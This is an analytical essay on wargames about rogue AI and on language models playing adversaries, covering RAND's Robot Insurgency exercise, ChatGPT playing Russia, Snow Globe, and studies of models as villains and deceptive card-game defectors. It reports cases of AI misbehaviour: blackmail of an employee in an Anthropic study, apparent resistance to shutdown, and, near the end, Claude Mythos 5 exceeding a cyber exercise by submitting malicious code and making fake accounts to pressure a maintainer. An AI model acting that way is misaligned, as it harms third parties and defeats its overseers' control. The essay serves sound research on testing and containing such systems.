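Isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital or a bank that depends on it. Participants worried about the social and economic effects of emergency measures and asked for better estimates of those effects.

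### What the participants could not do

The participants wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but they had no list of which ones to disconnect first. They instead used the government's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors, which was too general. They also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown, since private companies own and operate most of the systems and many of the robots may come from abroad. Some suggested building physical off-switches into machines, in case the AI had taken over the software. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights.

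Participants in RAND's 1995 exercise were more sceptical of shutdowns. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes this Day After exercise, which was run six times and concerned Iranian cyberattacks during a conflict over Saudi Arabia. Those participants also struggled to tell who was attacking, but broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence. The difference may lie in the adversary, since disconnecting a power grid does not harm a hacker in another country but might stop an AI running on the grid's own computers.

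In all four Robot Insurgency runs, participants wanted to attack the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They wanted experts who could quickly capture a copy of the AI, study it, and work out who had made it and whether its release was an accident. Much of that expertise is in AI companies, so some participants proposed arranging emergency partnerships with those companies beforehand.

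To get through the crisis, all four groups also wanted a private channel to Beijing set up in advance and backups for essential systems such as finance, food and health care. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the world's telecommunications, so the government would need another way to contact everyone it wanted help from. Some participants in every run wanted plans to keep developing AI for cyberdefence during the crisis. This could conflict with a shutdown, as in the Washington game where the players unplugged the AIs that might have helped them.

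Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither could agree on what civilians should do. Some participants thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the government needed and make the damage worse.

### What a script makes possible

Because the AI is scripted, nobody has to work out how the agents spread worldwide in a week, and no game master has to judge whether the plan would succeed. The participants accept that the spread has happened and spend the two hours on their own response, which officials know more about than how a superintelligence thinks.

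The script also makes it easier to explain differences between groups. Suppose one group asks China for help in the second turn and another prepares for war. Both received essentially the same news, so the difference is more likely to come from who the participants were and how their discussion went than from anything the AI did.

Such exercises are also easy to repeat. By October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios, including Robot Insurgency, according to Girven, a member of the team. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says it has run hundreds of Day After simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus, and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 runs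 about economic and social disruption. The four runs of Robot Insurgency are few by comparison.

### An adversary that cannot react

The economist Thomas Schelling, whom the same blog quotes, thought a game needed at least two groups making decisions, neither of which knew everything the other was planning. Otherwise the players could not misread, threaten or bargain with each other. Robot Insurgency has one group and a script, so it would not meet his definition. It would probably also fail the UK Ministry of Defence's test, because the second turn happens regardless of what the group decided in the first.

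The participants thought they could fight a rogue AI only with China's help, and that they would confront China if it seemed responsible. Someone playing the AI who heard this would have had an excellent reason to forge evidence against China. The exercise uses a script instead, which can hide the culprit but can't frame anyone. In the second turn, the script also tells participants that the AI is definitely responsible, so they never have to ask whether the evidence is false.

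If someone played the AI, it could also adapt. It might already have copied itself elsewhere by the time the group isolated a data centre, or it might offer to restore the water supply if the government left it alone. Officials would then have to decide whether to negotiate. In Robot Insurgency, they receive no offers and can't find out whether the AI would accept one of theirs.

Nobody plays China either. All four groups agreed that they would need Chinese help, but none had to win it from a player who might suspect that the United States had built the AI. The exercise therefore shows that American participants wanted cooperation, but not whether they could have got it.

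#### Whether any response would work

Nobody tested the participants' proposals. A group could recommend an electromagnetic pulse without anyone ruling on how many of the AI's copies survived or how many hospitals lost power. Michael Vermeer, who helped write up the exercises, told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without thinking them through. Current models run in several data centres, and a rogue AI could copy itself to more, so stopping it might mean shutting down much of the internet.

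Vermeer (2025) addressed this problem separately in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, which examines the feasibility and risks of three extreme measures: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and the use of specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. Technical analysis of this kind can provide more evidence about whether a measure would work than another round of discussion could.

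The scenario also leaves open whether anyone could regain control. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread so far. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and argues that the second kind calls for immediate investment in resilience. The backups on the participants' wish list would be useful in either case, but a plan for counterattack would be much less useful if no counterattack could succeed. RAND could give some groups a version in which recovery is possible and others a version in which it isn't, and see whether they could tell which one they had.

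Smith and colleagues plan to change the exercise in future runs. Participants might be able to identify the attacker quickly, or find that the government has already protected critical infrastructure. These runs could show whether people would use a new capability and whether it would change their decisions, but the designers would still decide in advance that the capability worked.

### An AI without motives

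Leaving the AI's motives unspecified is realistic in one respect, since officials might have no idea what a rogue AI wanted if it attacked and refused to communicate. It also keeps the designers from presenting a guess about AI psychology as a finding.

But the participants still had to make assumptions about the AI's goals to choose a response. Deterrence requires knowing what an adversary fears losing, and bargaining requires knowing what it might accept. The participants asked for a better understanding of what might motivate a rogue AI so they could try to communicate with it. They also wanted rules of engagement for an autonomous adversary that exists mainly in computer networks.

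When someone plays the AI with a secret goal, their choices can reveal it, for example by showing that the AI wants to survive. The AI in Robot Insurgency has no hidden goal, so if one participant thinks it is defending itself and another thinks it is after computing power, neither can be wrong. Participants can therefore easily fall into mirror-imaging, and nobody can correct them because nobody in the room knows what the AI wants.

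The AI's missing motives may also have steered the groups towards force. The groups had nobody to talk to and nothing to offer, so isolating and attacking the AI were the obvious choices. Their unanimous wish to attack is therefore weak evidence that officials would refuse to negotiate with an AI that was willing to talk.

### Four runs, interpreted by the people who ran them

RAND made small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action as it learned from earlier runs, so the groups didn't all face exactly the same exercise. This weakens the comparison between groups that a fixed script is supposed to allow. Smith and colleagues usually report how many groups raised a point, but not how many people agreed with it.

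RAND analysts who had observed the sessions also chose the main themes from written notes. They were looking for unresolved questions, missing capabilities and missing plans, so the themes would barely reflect the views of a participant who thought the government already had what it needed. The exercise's design partly produced the finding that identifying the attacker is important, because the scenario withheld the attacker's identity and asked participants how they would respond without knowing it. The finding that the possible responses conflict is stronger, because a reader can check the reasoning without having attended.

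The prepared options may also have influenced the discussion. Peter deLeon, who wrote about scenario design for RAND in 1973, warned that a menu of actions can unintentionally favour some choices and discourage players from inventing new ones. The menu is realistic, because senior officials work from options their staff prepare, but it makes it harder to tell which ideas came from the participants.

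Robert Levine, another critic of crisis games, worried in the 1960s that playing through a plausible scenario would make it seem probable. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) makes a similar complaint about AI companies' own "day after" exercises, reported a week earlier in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Lawson argues that the exercises repeat a thirty-year-old cybersecurity story in which catastrophe is inevitable and only its aftermath, or fear of it, will move Congress to act. One of his examples is a 1996 RAND scenario in which Iran launches devastating cyberattacks. He writes that in the present war with Iran, cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses.

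Lawson accepts that contingency planning is valuable, and Girven describes RAND's aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Some of the preparations participants asked for would be useful even if the scenario is unlikely. Manual backups for a water system, for example, would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or a storm. But an electromagnetic pulse weapon reserved for rogue AIs is much harder to justify without some estimate of how likely such an AI is, and the exercises do not provide one.

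## Language models as human adversaries: ChatGPT plays Russia

Unlike RAND's scripted AI, a language model can react to what the players do. In November 2025, the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia in an Arctic crisis against fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries. Because the model was playing a real government, people who had studied the Russian government could judge how well it did.

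NSI was testing the AI player, not the attachés. It calls the model "ChatGPT 4.0", which probably means GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Both were more than a year old by then, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled wargame, held the same month as NSI's exercise to test how well people and AI could work together.

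### The prompt

NSI's prompt told the model to consider Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation, and then announce a single national decision. The institutions had numerical weights, with the largest given to Putin's regime. The others included the defence and foreign ministries, the security service (FSB) and the foreign intelligence service (SVR).

An escalation penalty counted against risky moves. It averaged the risks that NATO would retaliate, that China would disapprove, and that Russia would become unstable at home. If each risk runs from 0 to 1, sinking a Norwegian patrol boat might score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, for a penalty of 0.6. Cutting oil exports might score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for a penalty of 0.2. The model should then cut exports unless sinking the boat would gain Russia much more.

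Events could change the weights. If NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1, and if the diplomatic backlash grew, the foreign ministry's rose by 0.1. These rules were only text in a prompt, and no separate program did the arithmetic, so the model may have followed the numbers only loosely.

### Five turns near Svalbard

The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by the Northern Fleet, anchored near Svalbard in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. The attachés had to decide whether the platform was a commercial venture or a military encroachment. They had thirty minutes each turn to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, NATO did nothing that turn, though individual countries could still act. A game master checked the model's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them. NSI says in one place that the five turns together covered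 about 24 hours, and in another that each turn did.

When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. At the same time, it staged media footage that made the boarding look like aggression and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some of the attachés then wanted to keep pressing, while others feared that NATO would lose the public argument.

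The model also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" and cited SOLAS, a 1974 treaty on safety at sea, as its legal basis. The Latvian attaché pointed out that SOLAS does not provide for such zones. NSI lists the citation among the model's factual errors but also praises the model for inventing a legal framework that the attachés found awkward to rebut. A real Russian government might well misquote a treaty on purpose, and nothing in the output showed whether the model was bluffing or mistaken about the law.

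The model made another, clearer mistake when it offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. The game master evidently missed this during the check.

### What the experts thought

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found that the model followed a consistent strategy over several turns and forced NATO into difficult choices. They also thought its tendency to choose ambiguous, deniable moves was realistic. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a separate 2026 wargame on Svalbard and Estonia in which the red team playing Russia likewise tried to divide the alliance without starting an open war. The similarity may mean that both portrayals were accurate, or that both relied on the same conventional picture of Russia.

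The main criticism was that the model was too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion. The specialists expected more volatility and more gestures meant to shock, and one compared Russia's approach to a repeated game of chicken. They also said the model's play lacked the private leader-to-leader contacts that Russia has used in past crises, and the suspicion they believe Moscow has of even well-meant Western actions.

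The model was also predictable, raising the pressure step by step, sometimes apparently regardless of what NATO had done, whereas the specialists said that Russia swings between restraint and sudden, excessive force. Its plans never suffered from broken equipment, corruption or subordinates who lied to their superiors. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which did not seem to serve any Russian aim.

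Finally, the model described what a move achieved but not why it had preferred that move to the alternatives. This was mainly a problem for the game master and the evaluators, who could not tell a subtle plan from a random one without the explanation. NSI thinks it made the game less realistic for the attachés, who could not work out what Russia intended. But uncertainty about intent is part of a crisis, because real governments don't give their opponents an honest account of their reasons.

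### Prompt or training?

NSI blames some of these faults on its own prompt and others on the way language models learn from text. The table lists both kinds of explanation, including some that NSI did not give.

| Fault | What the prompt may explain | What training may explain |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear threats or outbursts | A penalty for risk and no mention of brinkmanship | A habit of giving sensible, consensus-style answers |
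| Little trace of Putin's character | A large weight for his regime, but no description of how he takes decisions | The same habit |
| Steady, predictable pressure | Changes of only 0.1 after major events | A tendency to repeat familiar patterns |
| Few aggressive covert operations | No mention of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency | Possibly reluctance to propose them |
| Plans that always work | No shortages or obstacles | Reliance on tidy written accounts of strategy |
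| Thin explanations | A request for only two or three sentences | Probably little |
| False statements about law and trade | No step for checking facts | A tendency to produce plausible errors |

One game cannot separate the two columns, but NSI could do so with fairly little work because it recorded every move. It could give the model the same situations and the attachés' original moves, but without the penalty. If nuclear threats appeared, the penalty was probably suppressing them. It could then give the original prompt to other models and see which faults remained.

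Repeating the game would also show how much of the result was luck. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise nuclear-armed states in crises, and put each question to each model five times. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the questions. A model that made nuclear threats on 15 per cent of its turns would still make none in about 44 per cent of five-turn games.

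#### Newer models that did threaten nuclear war

Other models have been much less restrained than NSI's Russia. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats. The models could make concessions, from minor ones to complete surrender, but never did.

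GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with and without a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost every match against the other models, and it rarely used tactical nuclear weapons. With one, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of its matches. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. Payne suspects that the restraint comes from training in which people rate a model's answers and reward harmless ones, but he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

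These games suggest that the lack of nuclear threats in the Arctic scenario did not simply reflect a fixed tendency of language models. But the comparison is loose, because Payne's scenarios were about nuclear crises from the start and listed nuclear options, while NSI's began with a drilling platform.

One of NSI's proposed remedies is to describe the leader's personality in the prompt. Payne's games did something similar by telling the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable. Gemini embraced the role and described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait". GPT-5.2 sometimes played the same leader but never described unpredictability as a strategy. A better description of Putin might therefore make Russia more volatile with one model and make little difference with another.

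#### Small changes in wording

Naming a different country can change a model's advice considerably. In otherwise identical situations, the models in the study by Jensen and colleagues chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be realistic, since states have different nuclear doctrines. When the models advised China, a quarter of the answers in a small sample mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But the study had no human answers to compare with, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from stereotypes rather than knowledge.

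Even a sentence unrelated to the crisis can change how willing a model is to start a war. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was about 21. Adding "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered it to about 7, with a drop for every model. The likelihood of winning had been the most important factor for 17 of the models, but with the added sentence, civilian deaths became most important for 12. A designer who mentions that the game is a test might get a milder adversary without intending to.

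#### Two opposite theories about training

There is some evidence that training contributes to the reasonable tone. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions as students in four crisis simulations. The prompts did not come from NSI, yet the models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation and reasoned little about how to beat an opponent. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Agreement was lowest in an Arctic scenario in which Russia was one of the players. The students were not specialists, so a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong.

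Results from a simpler game suggest that language models are predictable opponents. In Colonel Blotto, players divide a limited force among several battlefields without seeing how their opponents have divided theirs. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that the models' plans in a Blotto tournament looked coherent but were more stereotyped than people's, and people did better.

However, Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, expect models trained on the public record to be too ready to escalate. They argue that the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and express their doubts in private.

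NSI uses training to explain a model that was too cautious, and Panda and Reddie use it to explain models that were too aggressive. Both could be right about different models or stages of training. But an explanation that fits either result does little to help a designer predict how a model will play.

### Simulated experts in 2024

An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared models with experts in a simulated crisis near Taiwan. Teams advised the US president, so the models played American officials rather than the adversary. The models and the human teams played the same two-move game separately.

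Accounts of this study give different numbers of experts because there are two versions. The 2024 conference paper by Lamparth and colleagues compares 107 experts in 21 teams with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An enlarged version, which is the source of the figures below, has 214 experts in 48 teams and adds GPT-4o.

A single model wrote the whole discussion among six imaginary advisers and then chose from 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts on only ten and nine. The president's orders were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation, but GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with these orders than without them.

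The imaginary advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when they told the models that the advisers had to argue. In another test, they described all the advisers on a team as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths. This made no statistically significant difference to what the teams did.

All three models are now old, so the study is more useful as history than as a guide to current models. But the harmony resembles a fault in NSI's game. The prompt in that game asked for a one-line summary of each institution's view, yet the simulated Russia still acted as if its officials never obstructed one another.

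### Snow Globe: open-ended games with model players

In most of these studies, the models chose from a fixed list of actions. Snow Globe, a free program from IQT Labs, lets them propose any action. IQT Labs is part of In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) explains how the program works.

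One model acts as the game master, called "control", and others act as players, each with an optional persona. Every player receives the story so far and describes what it would do. Control then combines these plans into an account of what happens next, and is instructed to "Include unexpected consequences." That account becomes part of the story for the next turn. A person can take any of these roles, so a human player can face a model or have several models as advisers.

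Hogan and Brennen used Snow Globe to play HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about accidents involving AI. In their example, a company's chess robot breaks a seven-year-old opponent's finger. A single model, playing the company's management, apologises, offers to support the child's treatment, and promises an investigation, and a recall if the robot is at fault. When employees complain that they heard about the accident from outsiders, the model promises them regular open meetings. Snow Globe plays a game in less than a minute, compared with twenty minutes or more for people.

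The answers are sensible, but none suggests blaming the child or keeping the investigation secret, as a bad manager might. An exercise about a rogue lab would need a player willing to do both.

#### Hawks, doves and sociopaths

Hogan and Brennen also tested whether personas matter, using two invented countries that both claim the same province. The personas were a "dove", which had to avoid war at all costs, and a "hawk", which had to protect its country's interests even if that meant starting a war. Hogan and Brennen ran each combination of personas 20 times.

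| Leaders | Games with armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| One dove, one hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

The gap between one war and four could easily be chance, but the increase to 14 is too large for that. Hogan and Brennen contrast this with the Taiwan study, where sociopaths and pacifists all behaved alike. But the two results are compatible. The Snow Globe personas specified a goal and whether war was an acceptable way to reach it, so the models only had to follow an instruction. The Taiwan study described the advisers' characters and left the models to work out how such people would act, while the president's orders stayed the same. It seems easier to give a model a goal than the temperament NSI's critics were asking for.

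The control also had a part in the Snow Globe result, because it decided whether two sets of plans led to war.

#### People and personas together

The CIA has tried Snow Globe with its own staff. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the agency's journal, describes an April 2025 game in which six people worked on a geopolitical crisis. Each chose an AI assistant with a particular outlook. The Pacifist preferred the least aggressive option and the Aggressor the most aggressive, while others concentrated on details or the long term.

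These assistants were advisers, not opponents. Three-quarters of survey respondents said their assistant had suggested something they had not considered. Probably only four of the six people responded, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. The assistants also kept to their personas without reminders. When asked about Ukraine, the Tactician mentioned long-term questions but concentrated on Ukraine's immediate role.

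That game used GPT-4o. In earlier tests with Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, its answers often drifted towards diplomacy even when this contradicted the persona. GPT-3.5 had the same problem to a lesser degree. Brennan and colleagues conclude that larger models often portray personas more faithfully, which is encouraging for designers using current models.

The team has also based personas on historical foreign leaders, using public sources such as Wikipedia, and found that these personas could change the course of a game. But a persona can do that without resembling the leader. Testing the resemblance would require comparing the persona's decisions with the leader's own.

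### Checking the performance

NSI's specialists made that kind of comparison for Russia and found specific things to fix. A revised prompt could add the GRU, describe Putin's tolerance for risk, and make the model much more aggressive after a humiliation. It could also state an objective for Russia that the game master knows, so evaluators can tell whether a move serves it.

But this kind of check has weaknesses even for a well-studied country. The specialists presumably knew they were assessing a machine, which may have made them quicker to call it "logical". NSI could instead give them unlabelled records of games, some with a model playing Russia and some with a human red cell, and ask them to assess each in the same way. If they also found the human players too rational, the exercise itself would be part of the problem.

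If designers revised the prompt until the specialists were satisfied, the model would reproduce the specialists' beliefs about Russia, including any mistaken ones, and the attachés would be practising against those beliefs. Past crises provide a more independent test, but the model's training data may include how they ended. A fairer test would compare the model's moves with Moscow's in a crisis that began after that data was collected. Designers who cast a model as a misaligned AI have no real counterpart whose behaviour they can compare with the model's.

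## Language models cast as a misaligned AI

Designers have no real misaligned AI to check a model's performance against, so they need to know where the model gets the character from. The model can draw on what people have written about AI, tendencies it acquired in training, and the designers' prompt.

The models in NSI's game and Snow Globe's demonstrations played governments and companies rather than a misaligned AI. Experiments with fictional villains and hidden-role games give some idea of how a model would perform in that role.

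### A familiar character

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing. If the model is given a description of a character and the start of a dialogue, the most likely continuation is what such a character would say. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) therefore describes a chatbot as playing a role, even when the role is a helpful assistant. Companies choose that role through prompts and further training, but a conversation can lead the model into a different one.

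The AI that attacks people to protect itself is a stock character, and Shanahan and colleagues mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the *Terminator* films and *Ex Machina*. A designer who asks for a misaligned AI without giving more detail may get a character like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*, but with more modern vocabulary. The training data presumably also includes writing about AI safety. A model that has learned from *AI 2027* might play something like Agent-4, and players who know the scenario might find the performance convincing because they recognise it.

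This account fits a base model best, which has only learned to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well it fits models that companies have trained further, and that the performer and the character may become harder to tell apart in those models. They cite an experiment in which some kinds of training on human feedback made models more inclined to express a desire for self-preservation. A persona may therefore conflict with tendencies that the designers did not choose and may not know about.

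### Keeping a secret goal

An AI player usually has to pursue a hidden goal for several hours. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show why a model may not have one. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model told to think of an object without naming it need not settle on one, because each answer only has to be consistent with the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up and regenerates the model's final answer several times, the model may name different objects that all fit its earlier answers.

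A model told only that its character has a secret aim might act suspiciously for five turns and choose an aim only when somebody asks. This would undermine the discussion after the game, because the model could give a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with its earlier moves.

A goal draw solves part of the problem because the designers can put the result in the prompt. The model can also write its plan in a private log each turn, much like the hidden monologue that Shanahan and colleagues suggest for the game twenty questions. The game master can then check the moves against the log, or run the same turn several times to see whether the plan changes.

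Even a simple goal such as survival needs a definition. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a character based on a language model might try to preserve the hardware it runs on, all the copies now talking to users, or only the copy in the present conversation. It might also be content to stop if its state were saved and could be restarted later. A character with this last goal might accept a shutdown order in return for a backup, while one trying to preserve its hardware would care a great deal about a missile strike on a data centre. If the prompt says only that the AI wants to survive, the model may drift from one meaning to another during the game.

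### How well models play bad characters

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones*. The models received a profile of the character, a scene, and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

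Language models also graded the performances by finding out-of-character moments and rating each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). A performance started with 5 points. It lost half a point for every point of severity, plus a tenth of the worst rating, and gained 0.15 for each turn of dialogue. A character who spoke four times and made one mistake of severity 4 would score 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 3.2, which is about the average for a paragon.

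| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The gap between paragons and villains is therefore about as large as the drop in a performance's score if its one mistake were a point more severe, so models were worse at playing villains but not hopeless. Most of the drop comes between good characters with flaws and egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. This is more worrying for designers than the villains' score, because a misaligned AI may be closer to an egoist than to a sadist, and might harm people only because they were in its way.

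The models typically failed by lacking subtlety. In one scene from a fantasy series, a manipulative queen tries to charm her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match in which she insulted him and he threatened her. GLM-4.6, which scored highest at playing villains, wrote a guarded exchange in which each probed the other for weaknesses. An AI player as unsubtle as Opus 4.1's queen might reveal its hostility in the opening round, and the government team would conclude that rogue AIs are easy to spot.

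Yi and colleagues blame models' poor performance as villains on safety training, which discourages models from deceiving and manipulating people. The rankings partly support this explanation. Claude models were at or near the top of a leaderboard for general conversation, but came between 10th and 16th of 18 at playing villains. However, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 did worse than any of them, and the researchers did not compare the same model before and after safety training. The results for particular traits also don't fully fit the explanation, since models lost slightly more points, on average, for loyalty in paragons than for manipulativeness in villains.

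#### Good, evil and lawless

A second experiment found a much larger difference with a much weaker model. In *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, Starace and Soule (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, play a text adventure with an assigned moral profile and one of four motives, such as wealth or safety. The nine profiles resemble those of Dungeons & Dragons. Each combines good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic, which describe how far the character respects rules. Starace and Soule counted a game as a success if the model scored at least 0.80 for behaving as its profile required. The table gives the success rates in 1,438 games that the model played without outside interference.

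| | Good | Neutral | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | 84.1% | 42.6% | 38.9% |
| **Neutral** | 62.4% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| **Chaotic** | 54.9% | 22.4% | 5.1% |

The model rarely stayed in character as a chaotic villain. It played a lawful villain better than a character who was neither good nor evil and neither lawful nor chaotic, so evil was not its only difficulty. Perhaps it found bad aims easier to portray when the character pursued them in an orderly way, like the AI in "Optimal China" that gained power while obeying its developers' specification.

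No human players tried the same adventure, so some profiles may have been harder to score well with. Model size probably matters too, as it seemed to in the CIA's tests of Snow Globe, and current models are far more capable than the one tested.

### Deceiving other players

An AI player needs a convincing personality, but it also has to mislead people who are looking for deception. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LieCraft* with a card game for five models. At the start of each mission, every model secretly chooses to be a cooperator, who helps the mission, or a defector, who sabotages it.

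Each mission has up to five rounds. The models play cards in secret, see the shuffled results, discuss who might have played what, and vote on whether to continue. At the end, the cooperators can accuse someone. A defector earns a large bonus for enough sabotage, unless the cooperators identify a defector. The designers also made it possible for defectors to blame bad luck, which would lead a group of five honest players to play three harmful cards in about 9 per cent of missions.

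Olson and colleagues wrote ten versions with the same mechanics and different stories, including a fantasy quest, a hospital short of resources, and an insurance company that can profit by refusing valid claims. They ran over 1,000 games with 12 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 20 per cent. Since the models were playing the same game for the same kinds of reward, most of this difference must come from the models. A designer who swaps models without changing the prompt may get an AI that behaves very differently.

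How often Claude defected also depended on the story. It almost never defected in the stories about hospitals, parenting or policing, but did so about a quarter of the time in the fantasy quest, where sabotage looks most like part of a game. It defected about as often in a story about a criminal gang, which reverses the moral roles by making the defectors undercover police. A persona that works in a light-hearted scenario might fail in a realistic one.

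Claude was also the most successful defector, winning nearly half the games in which it chose that role. This record is based on relatively few games, because Claude seldom chose the role, and many of those games came from just two of the stories. GPT-4o classified the deceptive statements and found no outright lies among Claude's successful ones. Half shifted suspicion onto another player, and nearly all the rest used slanted persuasion.

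Later Claude models played literary villains poorly, so acting like a villain and fooling people may be largely separate skills. Fooling people is probably more useful in a wargame. A model playing a misaligned AI succeeds if the other players take it for a loyal assistant, even if the character is flat.

One way to try to fix an overly well-behaved model is to remove its safety training. Olson and colleagues tested something close to this, using models whose internal tendency to refuse requests had been suppressed. These models generally defected more often, especially those from the Gemma and DeepSeek families, but were worse at achieving their aims. A designer who picks an "uncensored" model may therefore get one that plays a misaligned AI more willingly but less skillfully. Very small models were even less skillful, and sometimes announced in the discussion that they were defectors.

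Olson and colleagues conclude that every model they tested was willing to act unethically. But defecting was one of two legitimate roles in their game, and players earned points for it. Lying in a game of poker is not wrong, and it is unclear how far the models' behavior differed from that.

### Is a misbehaving model only acting?

The same doubt applies to experiments that do not look like games. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines research on whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The paper, written by staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

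A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and many people thought apes were learning to combine words as humans do. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that AI researchers may also be prompting the behaviour they report.

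One example that Summerfield and colleagues discuss is a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A model working as a company's assistant learned from emails that an employee was having an affair, and in some runs used this to blackmail the employee. Anthropic acknowledged in the study's supplementary material that the scenario blocked other ways of reaching the model's goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such experiments show models can produce harmful behaviour, but think the results reveal little about how often it would happen in less contrived circumstances.

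They also think that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. Suppose researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs, and then tell it to shut down. If it sometimes keeps working, they may report that it resists being switched off. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anybody. This comparison is a good reason not to infer a survival instinct, but it is less reassuring to an operator who needs the model to stop, because conflicting instructions alone could keep it running.

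Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster well has not revealed a desire to hurt people, and the performance doesn't predict what they will do after the show. Shanahan and colleagues also describe models as performers, but conclude that role-play can still cause real harm. If a model can send emails or use a bank account, someone could lose money to it even if it is only playing a swindler.

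The comparison with an actor also assumes that the performer can tell the performance from reality. An actor who plays a thief does not steal from the audience. Researchers can test whether a model would also limit the behaviour to the role.

### When the target was real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to somebody's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment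 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

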